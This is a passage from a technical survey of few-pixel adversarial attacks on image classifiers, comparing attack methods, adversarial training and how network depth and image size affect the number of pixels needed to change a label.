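$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.71$$

If this prediction were right, the margin would fall to −0.31 and the label would change. GRS runs the network and gets a margin of 0.25, which is much higher than predicted but still lower than 0.40, so it keeps the swap and computes a new gradient. If the margin had been 0.46, GRS would have gone back to A, B and C and set C and D aside for the next attempt, whereas Sparse PGD would have continued from the worse image.

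Most of GRS's strength comes from its acceptance rule, which Sparse-RS already had. Making GRS accept every swap raised the robust accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 from 3.3% to 27.3% at 50 pixels. Changing the other rules had smaller effects. On five CIFAR-10 networks, using random corner colours weakened the attack by 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points, and choosing pixels at random weakened it by 0.5 to 1.3.

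A simple model in the paper shows why. Suppose 50 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the label changes when a set of 20 pixels includes at least 10 of them. A search that swaps random pixels and keeps only improvements succeeds after about 300 steps on average. If the gradient is uninformative, a search that accepts every change succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps.

The same formula roughly estimates how image size affects the search. If a 224×224 image also had 50 helpful pixels, random swaps would take about 15,000 steps, more than the usual limit of 10,000. If the number of helpful pixels grew in proportion to the image, they would take about 270 steps. A larger image is therefore harder to search only if helpful pixels make up a smaller share of it.

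### Results on ordinarily trained networks

The table shows how GRS and sparse-AutoAttack perform on two networks without special training, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Each result uses 1,000 or 2,000 images. The last column gives the approximate share of correctly labelled images that GRS fooled. This estimate assumes an accuracy without attack of 93.9% on CIFAR-10, which Zhong and Liu report for a similar ResNet-18, and 76.52% on ImageNet, which *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust networks, lists for a standard ResNet-50.

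| Dataset | Pixels changed | Share of image | Robust accuracy, GRS | Robust accuracy, sparse-AutoAttack | Correct labels changed by GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.29% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.49% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.98% | 0.1% | 0.1% | over 99% |
| ImageNet | 20 | 0.04% | 17.2% | 17.6% | 78% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 0.10% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 96% |
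| ImageNet | 100 | 0.20% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 99% |

The GRS result for three pixels comes from an earlier version of the attack, which is about equally strong on CIFAR-10.

Fooling the ImageNet network takes more changed pixels than fooling the CIFAR-10 network. Ten pixels fool the CIFAR-10 network on almost every image, while 20 leave the ImageNet network with a robust accuracy of 17.2%. But the number of pixels needed grows much less than the image size. The ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixels, but changing about the same share of correct labels takes only roughly seven times as many changed pixels when comparing three on CIFAR-10 with 20 on ImageNet, and about ten times as many when comparing five with 50.

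These ratios are better evidence than those from SparseFool or PGD-$\ell_0$, because the attacks are stronger and the comparison accounts for images that the networks already misclassified. They still do not isolate the effect of image size, because the ImageNet network is also deeper, has 100 times as many classes and was trained on different photographs.

The attacks may also be further from the true minimum on one dataset than on the other. GRS and sparse-AutoAttack each succeed on some images where the other fails. Counting an image as misclassified if either attack succeeds lowers robust accuracy to 5.0% on CIFAR-10 at five pixels and to 15.0% on ImageNet at 20 pixels, so the remaining gap to the true minimum seems modest on both datasets.

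Older attacks would have made the classifiers look more robust. At five pixels on CIFAR-10, σ-zero left 26.7% and PGD-$\ell_0$ left 23.5%. At 50 pixels on ImageNet, σ-zero left 5.7%, close to GRS, but PGD-$\ell_0$ left 48.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to σ-zero, which minimises the number of colour values it changes rather than the number of pixels.

### How training changes the count

Adversarial training attacks a network during training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. Most networks trained this way are trained only on small changes spread over the whole image. Zhong and Liu instead trained two CIFAR-10 networks on images altered by sparse PGD. One, sAT, uses standard adversarial training. The other, sTRADES, also learns to give similar outputs for the original and altered images. The attacks could change 120 pixels in training, compared with 20 in the test.

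The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels. The results for ordinary training and for training against a limited total change come from sparse-AutoAttack, and the rest come from GRS.

| Training | Networks | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Against a small change to every colour value | 5 | 84.6–92.4% (four networks) | 3.1–8.5% |
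| Against a small overall distance ($\ell_2$) | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 6.4–11.8% |
| Against a limited total change ($\ell_1$) | 2 | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Against few-pixel changes, sAT | 1 | 84.5% | 34.8% |
| Against few-pixel changes, sTRADES | 1 | 89.8% | 58.0% |

Training against whole-image changes helps more at smaller pixel budgets than at 20 pixels, where it looks almost useless. One ResNet-18 trained this way kept a robust accuracy of 45.2% at five pixels, compared with about 6% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell to 22.5% at ten pixels, 9.5% at 15 and 0.4% at 30.

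The effect of training against few-pixel changes is as large as the difference between the two datasets. Three pixels are enough to fool the ordinary ResNet-18 on most of the images it labels correctly. GRS needs between 15 and 20 pixels to fool sAT on half of its correctly labelled images, and more than 20 to do the same to sTRADES. All three networks have 18 layers and take 32×32 images, so neither depth nor image size can explain the difference. Someone comparing two networks of different sizes could easily mistake an effect of training for an effect of size.

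Training against few-pixel changes can also make classifiers of larger images much more robust. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Zhong and Liu's ordinary ResNet-34 had a robust accuracy of 0.0% when attacks could change 200 pixels, while a ResNet-34 trained this way had 61.2%.

Training against whole-image changes seems to help less on ImageNet. One ResNet-50 trained this way had a robust accuracy of 16.9% at 20 pixels under GRS, about the same as the ordinary ResNet-50. But it was less accurate without an attack, at 55.62%. GRS therefore fooled it on about 70% of correctly labelled images, compared with 78% for the ordinary network. The study also includes a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 with the same robust training, and comparing them is a better test of depth.

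### When a weak attack makes a network look safe

The sparse PGD results on sAT and sTRADES show how misleading a single attack can be. All of these attacks changed 20 pixels on the same 2,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| Attack | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse PGD, updating selected pixels | 75.4% | 84.0% |
| Sparse PGD, updating all pixels | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |

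Sparse PGD fools sAT on only about one in ten of the images sAT classifies correctly, so testing with sparse PGD alone would overstate sAT's robustness. GRS fools it on nearly six in ten, and Sparse-RS gets almost the same result as GRS without using the gradient.

The likely reason is that both networks were trained on images made by sparse PGD. Such training can defend against an attack by making the network more robust or by making its gradient misleading, which is known as gradient masking. On sAT and sTRADES, pixels that the gradient ranked high tended to be worse choices than pixels it ranked low. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already found this problem with whole-image attacks, where seven of nine defences from one conference relied on gradient masking.

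Training against a very weak attack can leave a network with no protection against stronger ones. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* describes a CIFAR-10 network trained on a one-step version of sparse PGD. The network correctly labelled 90.4% of images altered by that attack but only 77.5% of unaltered ones, and sparse-AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to 0.0%. The one-step attack chose poor pixel positions, so the network learned to handle changes that a stronger attack would not make. With softer training labels and added noise, one-step training reached a robust accuracy of 63.0% under sparse-AutoAttack, and 20-step training reached 65.5%.

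Attacks without gradients can also make a network look more robust than it is, especially on large images. On XCiT, an ImageNet vision transformer, robust accuracy at 50 pixels was 40.3% under the gradient-free Sparse-RS, 30.5% under the better version of sparse PGD, and 26.4% under GRS. Someone who tested only with Sparse-RS might attribute the apparent extra robustness to image size.

The robust accuracies measured with GRS can fall further if the attack runs for more steps. When the researchers ran the earlier version of GRS on sTRADES for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000, the model's robust accuracy dropped from 58.0% to 55.3%.

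## Separating network depth from image size

Almost all the comparisons between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet used different networks for the two datasets. Separating the effect of depth from that of image size requires comparing networks of different depths on images of the same size, and networks of the same depth on images of different sizes. Few-pixel studies offer only rough versions of both comparisons.

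### How far one changed pixel spreads

Each layer spreads a pixel's change over a wider area, which could dilute the change and might therefore protect deeper networks. A 3×3 convolution adds one cell on every side of that area. A 2×2 pooling layer halves the area's width, rounding up if the width is odd. If the width is even, the result is either half or one cell more than half, depending on how the area lines up with the pooling blocks.

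The table shows how much of the grid a pixel near the middle of the image can affect at each stage of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers and five pooling layers.

| Stage | 32×32 image | 224×224 image |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 convolutions | 5×5 of 32×32 | 5×5 of 224×224 |
| First pooling | 3×3 of 16×16 | 3×3 of 112×112 |
| After 4 convolutions | 7×7 of 16×16 | 7×7 of 112×112 |
| Second pooling | 4×4 of 8×8 | 4×4 of 56×56 |
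| After 7 convolutions | all of 8×8 | 10×10 of 56×56 |
| Third pooling | all of 4×4 | 6×6 of 28×28 |
| After 10 convolutions | all of 4×4 | 12×12 of 28×28 |
| Fourth pooling | all of 2×2 | 6×6 of 14×14 |
| After 13 convolutions | all of 2×2 | 12×12 of 14×14 |
| Fifth pooling | the only cell | all of 7×7 |

After seven convolutions, the pixel can affect the whole grid for the small image but only about 3% of it for the large one. By the last pooling layer, it can affect every cell in both. Pixels near the edge can affect fewer cells, and one in the corner of a 224×224 image can affect only 9 of the final 49.

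These areas show where a change can reach, but not how strong it is there. If a pixel rises by 1 and the change passes through three convolutions, each with nine equal weights and no ReLU, it spreads to 49 cells whatever the weight. With weights of 1/9, the changes in those cells add up to 1. With weights of 1/5, the total grows by a factor of 1.8 per layer and reaches 5.8. With weights of 1/12, the total shrinks to 0.42.

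The later layers determine how the total change affects the margin. A layer that adds up the 49 cells passes the whole change on, while one that adds half of them and subtracts the other half may cancel it. ReLU can also block the change, and max-pooling can discard it. These effects depend on the trained weights, so neither the number of layers nor the width of the area is enough to predict whether one pixel will change the label.

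### Tracing the spread in a residual network

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced these changes through a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A ResNet, or residual network, has shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to the block's output. Each convolutional layer produces one grid per filter. At each of these layers, Vargas and Su subtracted the altered image's grids from the original's, then took either the largest or the average difference at each position across the grids. They call the resulting pictures propagation maps.

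In one successful attack, the change started at a single spot and spread until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's grid. The largest differences rose and fell from layer to layer, but the average difference stayed about the same, so the change did not fade with depth.

The failed attacks were often hard to tell apart from the successful ones. In an image of a cat, the change almost disappeared by the last layer. In an image of a horse, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52% without changing the label. In an image of an airplane, the change also spread strongly, but the confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

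Vargas and Su then averaged the maps over 318 successful attacks and 682 failed ones. The failed attacks tended to start farther from the centre of the image and spread more evenly. The average size of the difference in each layer did not separate the two groups. The formulas as printed do not take absolute values, so increases and decreases could cancel in the average, which may hide some of the difference between the groups.

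They also tested whether changing a pixel next to a successful one would fool the network. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on the ResNet and on LeNet, a small early convolutional network. For each success, they applied the same colour change to one of the eight neighbouring pixels instead, and then to a random pixel anywhere in the image.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Successful one-pixel attacks | 2,934 (59%) | 1,638 (33%) |
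| Same change to a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change to a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The rates for neighbouring pixels are almost equal, although the ResNet is much deeper and harder to fool. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in small regions of the image rather than in isolated pixels. This makes sense for a convolutional network, because neighbouring pixels pass through the same filters and largely affect the same cells.

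The result also helps explain why differential evolution works. An effective pixel has about 2.5 effective neighbours on average, so a search that lands near one can often move towards it. The rate for random pixels suggests that the same colour change works at about 32 of the 1,024 positions in a vulnerable image on the ResNet, and at about 50 on LeNet. Vargas and Su did not test larger images, where the effective regions may fill a smaller share of the image.

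### Seven architectures at one image size

Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, ran a few-pixel attack on seven kinds of network, all trained on CIFAR-10. The attack encodes positions and colours the same way as the one-pixel attack but searches mainly with CMA-ES. The table gives the success rate on 100 random images per network, apparently counting only images that the network labelled correctly.

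| Network | Accuracy without attack | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 73.57% | 58% | 86% | 94% | 99% |
| CapsNet | 79.03% | 21% | 37% | 49% | 57% |
| AllConv | 88.46% | 11% | 31% | 57% | 77% |
| NiN | 90.87% | 18% | 62% | 81% | 90% |
| ResNet | 92.67% | 12% | 52% | 73% | 85% |
| DenseNet | 94.54% | 9% | 43% | 66% | 78% |
| WideResNet | 95.12% | 11% | 55% | 75% | 94% |

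LeNet is shallow and by far the easiest to fool, which fits the usual explanation. But CapsNet, which groups its neurons into units called capsules, is the hardest to fool with five or ten pixels, and its standard form has only three layers. AllConv is about as hard to fool as DenseNet, a much deeper network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones. The attack succeeded more often on WideResNet, a residual network with extra filters in each layer, than on AllConv. Su and colleagues also found AllConv harder to fool than the deeper VGG16 on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

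Accuracy does not explain the order either. LeNet and CapsNet are the two least accurate networks, yet they are at opposite ends of the ranking.

The one-pixel success rates vary too much between sets of images to rank most of the networks. When Kotyan and Vargas repeated the attack on different images, the one-pixel rate rose from 12% to 29% on the ResNet and from 11% to 24% on AllConv. The ten-pixel rates changed by six percentage points or less, and LeNet and CapsNet stayed at the two extremes.

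The CapsNet row may also come from a different search method. Its four numbers match the results Kotyan and Vargas give elsewhere for differential evolution, while the ResNet row matches their results for CMA-ES. With CMA-ES, the ten-pixel attack fooled CapsNet on only 41% of images, so CapsNet would still be the hardest network to fool.

Kotyan and Vargas also raised the budget to as many as 127 pixels, but still could not fool CapsNet on 12 of the 100 images. They summarised each network by the area beside its curve of success against budget, where a larger area means the attack needed more pixels. CapsNet scored 2,493, AllConv 1,124, DenseNet 990, ResNet 674, NiN 528, WideResNet 425 and LeNet 138. CapsNet's score is 18 times LeNet's, although all seven networks take 32×32 images.

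The ranking changes when the attack alters every pixel slightly. When it could change each colour value by up to ten levels, the attack fooled CapsNet on 97% of images but AllConv on 75%. Whole-image attacks are therefore a poor way to judge whether depth protects a network against few-pixel attacks.

### Eighteen layers against fifty

The closest comparison of depths uses two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, which both classify 224×224 images into 1,000 classes. Salman and colleagues trained both to resist small changes to every pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives their robust accuracies under sparse-AutoAttack. It also gives those of two other networks with similar training, a ResNet-50 from Wong and colleagues and the vision transformer XCiT-S12.

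The last column of the table is each robust accuracy divided by the network's accuracy without attack, as listed by *RobustBench*. It estimates the share of correct labels that stay correct under attack. For the ResNet-18 at 20 pixels, it is 11.4 / 52.92, or 22%.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at 20 / 50 / 100 pixels | Correct labels kept at 20 / 50 / 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
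| ResNet-18 (Salman) | 52.92% | 11.4% / 4.2% / 1.3% | 22% / 8% / 2% |
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | 64.02% | 19.1% / 7.6% / 3.7% | 30% / 12% / 6% |
| ResNet-50 (Wong) | 55.62% | 16.9% / 7.6% / 4.6% | 30% / 14% / 8% |
| XCiT-S12 | 72.34% | 46.1% / 28.4% / 14.7% | 64% / 39% / 20% |

The ResNet-50 is harder to fool even after this adjustment. Interpolating between the pixel budgets suggests that an attack would have to change a little over 30 pixels to do as much damage to Salman's ResNet-50 as 20 pixels do to the ResNet-18, and about 80 to match the damage from 50. The ResNet-50 therefore requires roughly 1.6 times as many pixels, with nearly three times as many layers. Fooling an ordinary ImageNet network took seven to ten times as many pixels as fooling an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so depth is unlikely to account for most of that gap.

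A weakness in sparse-AutoAttack does not seem to explain the result. Counting an image as fooled if either sparse-AutoAttack or GRS succeeds lowers the shares still classified correctly at 20 pixels to 18% for the ResNet-18 and 26% for Salman's ResNet-50, which leaves a similar gap. The adjustment is approximate because the accuracies without attack were not measured on the same 1,000 photographs as the attacks.

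Depth may not be the cause of the 1.6-fold difference. The ResNet-50 also has more learned weights, about 26 million compared with 12 million in the ResNet-18, and its last block produces 2,048 grids instead of 512. Both networks have sixteen 3×3 convolutions. The 32 additional layers in the ResNet-50 are all 1×1 convolutions, which mix the grids at one position without spreading a change to its neighbours, so if these layers protect the network, it is not by spreading each pixel's effect more widely.

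*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also tests more directly whether each pixel counts for less in a deeper network. On images where a search had failed to fool the network after 1,000 steps, the researchers restored one changed pixel and measured how far the margin recovered. For a randomly chosen changed pixel, the average recovery was 0.051 on the ResNet-18 and 0.058 on Salman's ResNet-50.

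If depth reduced each pixel's effect, the second number should have been clearly lower. The ResNet-50 may need more changed pixels because it starts with larger margins, which would fit its higher accuracy. The evidence is weak because the two networks may produce scores on different scales and the measurement leaves out the images that were easiest to fool.

On CIFAR-10, the same study's results show no consistent effect of depth. Among networks trained against a small change to every colour value, the deeper ones did slightly worse. Two 18-layer networks kept 7% and 9% of their correct labels under a 20-pixel attack, while two 28-layer WideResNets kept about 6% each. Among networks trained against a small overall distance from the original image, the deeper ones did better, with the 18-layer networks keeping 5% and 8% and the 28-layer ones 9% and 15%. The deeper networks are also much wider,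 and the training data and methods differ within each group.

### A vision transformer on the same images

The difference between network designs is larger than the difference between the two ResNets. XCiT-S12 kept 20% of its correct labels when 100 pixels changed, about the same share that ResNet-18 kept when 20 pixels changed. This is a fivefold difference in pixels at the same image size. Adding the successes of GRS lowers both shares, but the difference remains about fivefold.

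A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them in its first block, so one changed pixel can influence every patch much sooner than in a ResNet. XCiT-S12 was not as easy to fool as it should have been if this wider spread made a pixel more damaging. However, the CIFAR-10 version of XCiT-S12 kept only 10% of its correct labels at 20 pixels, barely more than the 18-layer ResNets, so there is also little support for the idea that early spreading protects the network by diluting the change.

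With SparseFool, Modas and colleagues found smaller differences between ImageNet networks, but the attack changes many more pixels than necessary, which could hide differences in the minimum number needed to fool each network.

### Changing only the number of layers

In *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, Cheng and Hu (2020) compared ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers on handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained each network until it reached 99% accuracy on validation images, so differences in accuracy can explain little of any difference in robustness. They then inverted up to 200 pixels, chosen at random from the whole image, only the white pixels, only the black pixels, or the edges of the digit.

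The deeper ResNets were generally more robust. For the first three kinds of noise, most of the improvement came between 34 and 50 layers. For noise along the edges, each deeper network did better than the last. Cheng and Hu conclude that depth usually helps, but that the gains shrink as networks get deeper.

The change in block design between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 may also explain the jump in resistance between them. In the standard designs, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use blocks of two 3×3 convolutions, while ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 use blocks with one 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions.

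Comparisons with other designs also weaken the case that depth makes a network more robust. After 40 changes, ResNet-50 labelled 81% to 88% of the digits correctly, depending on the kind of noise, while VGG-19, with fewer than half as many layers, labelled 93% to 97% correctly. A network with a single hidden layer and no convolutions scored 87% to 92% and beat ResNet-50 on three of the four kinds of noise.

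These changes were random, and resistance to random changes can be a poor guide to resistance to an attack, as the VGG16 results of Su and colleagues show. Cheng and Hu also enlarged the digits from 28×28 to 56×56 before training and turned each changed pixel into a 2×2 square to match. They did not compare the two sizes, so their experiment does not measure the effect of image size.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) comes closer to varying depth alone, but its attacks can change every pixel. The researchers trained convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers. Robustness rose significantly from one layer to two and only marginally from two to three. In the one-layer network, changing the number of grids had almost no effect. If this also held for few-pixel attacks on deep networks, the ResNet-50's greater width would matter less, but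 a one-layer network is very different from a ResNet.

A network's vulnerability may depend more on its early layers than on its depth. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) retrained different parts of VGG and ResNet networks on ordinary and adversarial images. They found that vulnerability was associated with the early layers, which detect simple features, and that retraining only the later layers was not enough to make a network robust. If the same is true of few-pixel attacks, adding layers at the end would do little to protect a network whose early layers respond too strongly to a changed pixel. However, Siddiqui and Breuel did not test few-pixel attacks, and Kotyan and Vargas found differences between the two types of attack, so the same result may not hold.

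### Eighteen layers on small and large images

Salman's ResNet-18 for ImageNet and two 18-layer ResNets for CIFAR-10 were trained to resist the same type of change, so they can be used to compare image sizes at a fixed depth. When sparse-AutoAttack changed 20 pixels, the ImageNet network kept 22% of its correct labels, while the CIFAR-10 networks kept 7% and 9%. The larger ImageNet images were therefore harder to attack with the same number of pixels.

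One of the CIFAR-10 networks was tested at several pixel budgets, which allows an estimate of how many more pixels the larger images require. Its robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack was 44.3% at five pixels, 23.6% at ten, 10.8% at 15, 6.3% at 20 and 0.7% at 30. The table shows the budget that does the same damage as on ImageNet, found by dividing these figures by the network's accuracy without attack, 87.35%, and interpolating.

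| Correct labels kept | Pixels on ImageNet | Pixels on CIFAR-10, estimated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 20 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 8% | 50 | 19 | 2.6 |
| 2.5% | 100 | 27 | 3.7 |

The ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixels, but the attack needed only about two to four times as many changes, well below the seven to ten times needed for ordinary networks. Part of the reason may be that both networks here have 18 layers, whereas the ordinary ones had 18 and 50.

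Training probably accounts for more of the difference in the number of pixels needed. On CIFAR-10, changing three pixels was enough to leave an ordinary ResNet-18 with 22% of its correct labels. Training against whole-image changes raised the number needed about fourfold, to 12. On ImageNet, the same type of training had a much smaller effect.

The networks still differ in several ways besides image size:

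- **Classes.** The ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes instead of ten, which probably lowers the ratio.
- **First layers.** An ImageNet ResNet-18 normally starts with a 7×7 convolution and a pooling layer that together shrink the grid from 224×224 to 56×56. CIFAR-10 versions normally start with a 3×3 convolution and keep the full 32×32 grid. The grids at the end are closer in size, at 7×7 and 4×4.
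- **Training.** *RobustBench* tests the ImageNet networks against changes of up to 4/255 and the CIFAR-10 networks against changes of up to 8/255, and training usually matches the test. The CIFAR-10 networks also learned from artificially generated images. Both differences could have made them harder to fool and lowered the ratio further.

The ratio is very different for networks trained against few-pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer sAT network kept 70% of its correct labels when sparse-AutoAttack changed ten pixels. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, a 34-layer ResNet with the same type of training on ImageNet-100 kept 71% when the attack changed 200 pixels, 20 times as many. The ImageNet-100 network sorts images into 100 classes instead of ten, and its training may have covered larger pixel budgets. But ratios from under 2 to about 20 for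 the same type of attack show that image size alone does not determine how many pixels an attack needs.

A cleaner test of image size would rescale one set of photographs to several sizes, train the same architecture on each, and measure how many pixels an attack must change to be equally effective. For depth, it would add layers of one kind while keeping the images, network width and training the same. No few-pixel study seems to have run either test with an attack that searches for the pixels to change.

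The test of size would also require choosing whether to keep the same network for both images or adapt it to the larger one. With an unchanged VGG stack, changing one pixel affects only 3% of the grid after seven convolutions in a 224×224 photograph, but all of it in the 32×32 copy. Adding pooling layers for the larger image would bring these percentages closer together, but the two networks would then have different designs.

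## Theories of how the pixel count grows with image size

No few-pixel experiment has varied image size alone, so estimates of its effect on the number of pixels an attack needs come from theory. These estimates range from no growth to growth in proportion to the total number of pixels in the image. They differ mainly in their assumptions about which pixels the network is sensitive to and how much a pixel's value may change.

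### Three growth laws

The simplest approach treats the margin as a linear function of the pixels, so that the effects of several changes add up. The linear prediction for a full change to one pixel is often far off in real networks, so this approach is a better guide to growth than to actual counts. It needs four assumptions:

- The margin $m$ is the same for small and large images.
- Every pixel's colour can move the same distance $c$ in the direction that lowers the margin.
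- The total length of the gradient, $G = \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$, is the same for small and large images. Here $g_i$ is the slope of the margin for pixel $i$.
- A number $s$ of pixels share the sensitivity equally, and the rest have a slope of zero.

Each of the $s$ pixels then has a slope of $G/\sqrt{s}$. Changing $k$ of them lowers the margin by $kcG/\sqrt{s}$, so the label changes at about

$$k = \frac{m\sqrt{s}}{cG}$$

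If every pixel is equally important, $s$ equals the image size $n$, and the number of pixels needed grows as the square root of $n$. If the network relies on a fixed number of pixels however large the image is, $s$ stays the same, and so does the number needed.

The number of pixels needed can grow in proportion to $n$ if the gradient length is not fixed. Suppose someone enlarges a 32×32 image to 224×224 by turning each pixel into a 7×7 block of identical pixels, and the network begins by averaging each block. Each new pixel has 1/49 of the old slope, so an attacker has to recolour a whole block to do what one pixel did before. The gradient becomes shorter, because 49 slopes of 1/49 have a combined length of only 1/7. In the formula, the larger image raises the number of pixels needed sevenfold and the shorter gradient raises it sevenfold again, so it grows 49-fold, as $n$ does.

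The table applies the three laws to a margin just under 2.0. In the 32×32 image, each useful pixel can lower the margin by 0.5, so four are enough.

| In the 224×224 image | Drop in margin per pixel | Pixels needed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels share the sensitivity | 0.071 | 28 | 7 |
| A fixed number of pixels share it | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| The network averages each block | 0.010 | 196 | 49 |

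The eightfold rise in SparseFool's pixel count from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet is closest to the first row. This is weak support for an even spread, because a change in the margin alters the count just as directly. If the large image had twice the margin and a fixed number of useful pixels, the count would double even if each pixel's effect stayed the same.

### Why the gradient might keep its length

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that the typical length of each class score's gradient does not depend on image size, at least before training. The slope of a score with respect to one input value is a sum over all paths from that value to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU blocks it.

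Before training, software usually draws each weight at random, with an average of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to that unit. A ReLU blocks about half of its inputs, which cancels the 2. Take a network with $N$ input values and two fully connected hidden layers of $h_1$ and $h_2$ units. There are $h_1 h_2$ paths from each input value to a score, so the average squared slope is

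$$h_1 h_2 \times \frac{1}{N} \times \frac{1}{h_1} \times \frac{1}{h_2} = \frac{1}{N}$$

The layer widths cancel. Another layer of $h_3$ units would multiply the number of paths by $h_3$ and divide each path's contribution by $h_3$, so depth makes no difference either. The squares of the $N$ slopes add up to 1 for any image size, so a typical slope falls sevenfold, from 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image to 0.0026 for a 224×224 one.

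This is the even-spread law, but the researchers concluded that larger images are easier to attack. They studied attacks that change every value slightly, for which $N$ slopes of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ add up to about $\sqrt{N}$. A few-pixel attack uses only a fixed number of slopes, and each slope gets smaller as the image grows, so the same property of the network makes larger images harder to attack this way.

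The proof covers fully connected and convolutional layers, but not the shortcuts in a ResNet. Average pooling changes the result because averaging $a$ numbers shortens the gradient by a factor of $\sqrt{a}$. Adding a layer that averages 7×7 blocks therefore shortens it sevenfold, as in the block-averaging law. In the paper's experiments, networks with average pooling resisted whole-image attacks better than networks with max-pooling, but the difference was smaller than the theorem predicts.

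To test whether the pattern holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained separate networks for each size. The networks had the same number of weights and similar structures, and accuracy did not depend on image size. They measured the sum of the absolute slopes of the training loss. Between 32 and 256 pixels per side, this sum should grow eightfold if all pixels share the sensitivity, but stay constant if a fixed number of pixels share it or if the network averages each block.

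After ordinary training, the sum grew in proportion to the image's width, as the even-spread law predicts. Adversarial training weakened this growth, and strong adversarial training removed it. The researchers compare the effect of strong adversarial training to shrinking the images back to their original size before classifying them, which would mean averaging blocks of pixels. If so, going from 32 to 256 pixels per side would raise the minimum pixel count about eightfold for an ordinarily trained network and about 64-fold for one with strong adversarial training.

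Nobody seems to have tested this prediction with a few-pixel attack on the enlarged images. The attacks in the experiment changed each value by at most 0.08% of its range, and a linear approximation is far more accurate for changes that small than for a full pixel change. The available comparison of real datasets is evidence against the prediction. Among 18-layer networks trained against whole-image changes, attacks on the ImageNet network needed only two to four times as many changed pixels as attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, a smaller ratio than for ordinary networks. But ImageNet photographs are not enlarged copies of CIFAR-10 images, so a network is less likely to learn to average them in blocks.

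### When the attacker can choose the strongest pixels

Under the even-spread law, every pixel has the same slope. In a random network the slopes vary, and an attacker picks the pixels where they are largest. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) works out the effect for networks with random weights that sort black-and-white images into two classes, where changing a pixel means flipping one bit.

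Their informal argument starts from an output with a typical size of 1, whose sign gives the label. Flipping one of $n$ bits changes the output by a random amount of about $2/\sqrt{n}$. Among $n$ such amounts, the largest is about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ times the typical one. Each well-chosen flip therefore moves the output by $\sqrt{8 \ln n / n}$, and the label changes after about $\sqrt{n/(8 \ln n)}$ flips. The full proof, for very wide networks and large $n$, gives an average of at least

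$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi \ln n}}$$

This comes to about 5 flips for a 32×32 image and 27 for a 224×224 one, a 5.6-fold increase instead of sevenfold. The larger image has more pixels to choose from, so its best pixels are further above average.

Random flips behave differently because their effects partly cancel. After $h$ random flips, the output has typically moved by only $2\sqrt{h/n}$, so changing the label takes at least about $n/4$ flips. Simulations gave about $n/3$. For the same increase in image size, the number of random flips needed grows 49-fold, while the number of pixels an attacker must change grows only 5.6-fold. An experiment with random noise would therefore greatly exaggerate how much a larger image protects against an attacker.

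Depth does not affect the formula if the network has no biases, which are constants added to each unit's sum. With random biases, each additional ReLU layer makes the output respond a little less to a single flip, so the count rises somewhat. Depth can therefore help in theory, but this depends on the activation function. With some settings of the smoother tanh function, the count can instead shrink exponentially with depth.

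De Palma and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden layers to tell odd from even digits in 784-bit versions of MNIST images. The formula predicts 4.3 bit flips, and a greedy search needed about that many on random bit patterns. On real test digits, the search needed an average of 10.5 flips if the network had labelled the digit correctly and 2.3 if it had not. Training had moved the decision boundary away from images like those in the training set, which a theory of random networks cannot account for.

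In their follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) covered convolutions, pooling and the shortcuts in ResNets. They proved that, with high probability, the smallest total change that alters the label is at least of order $\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since no colour value can change by more than 1, the number of colour values that must change is also at least of that order.

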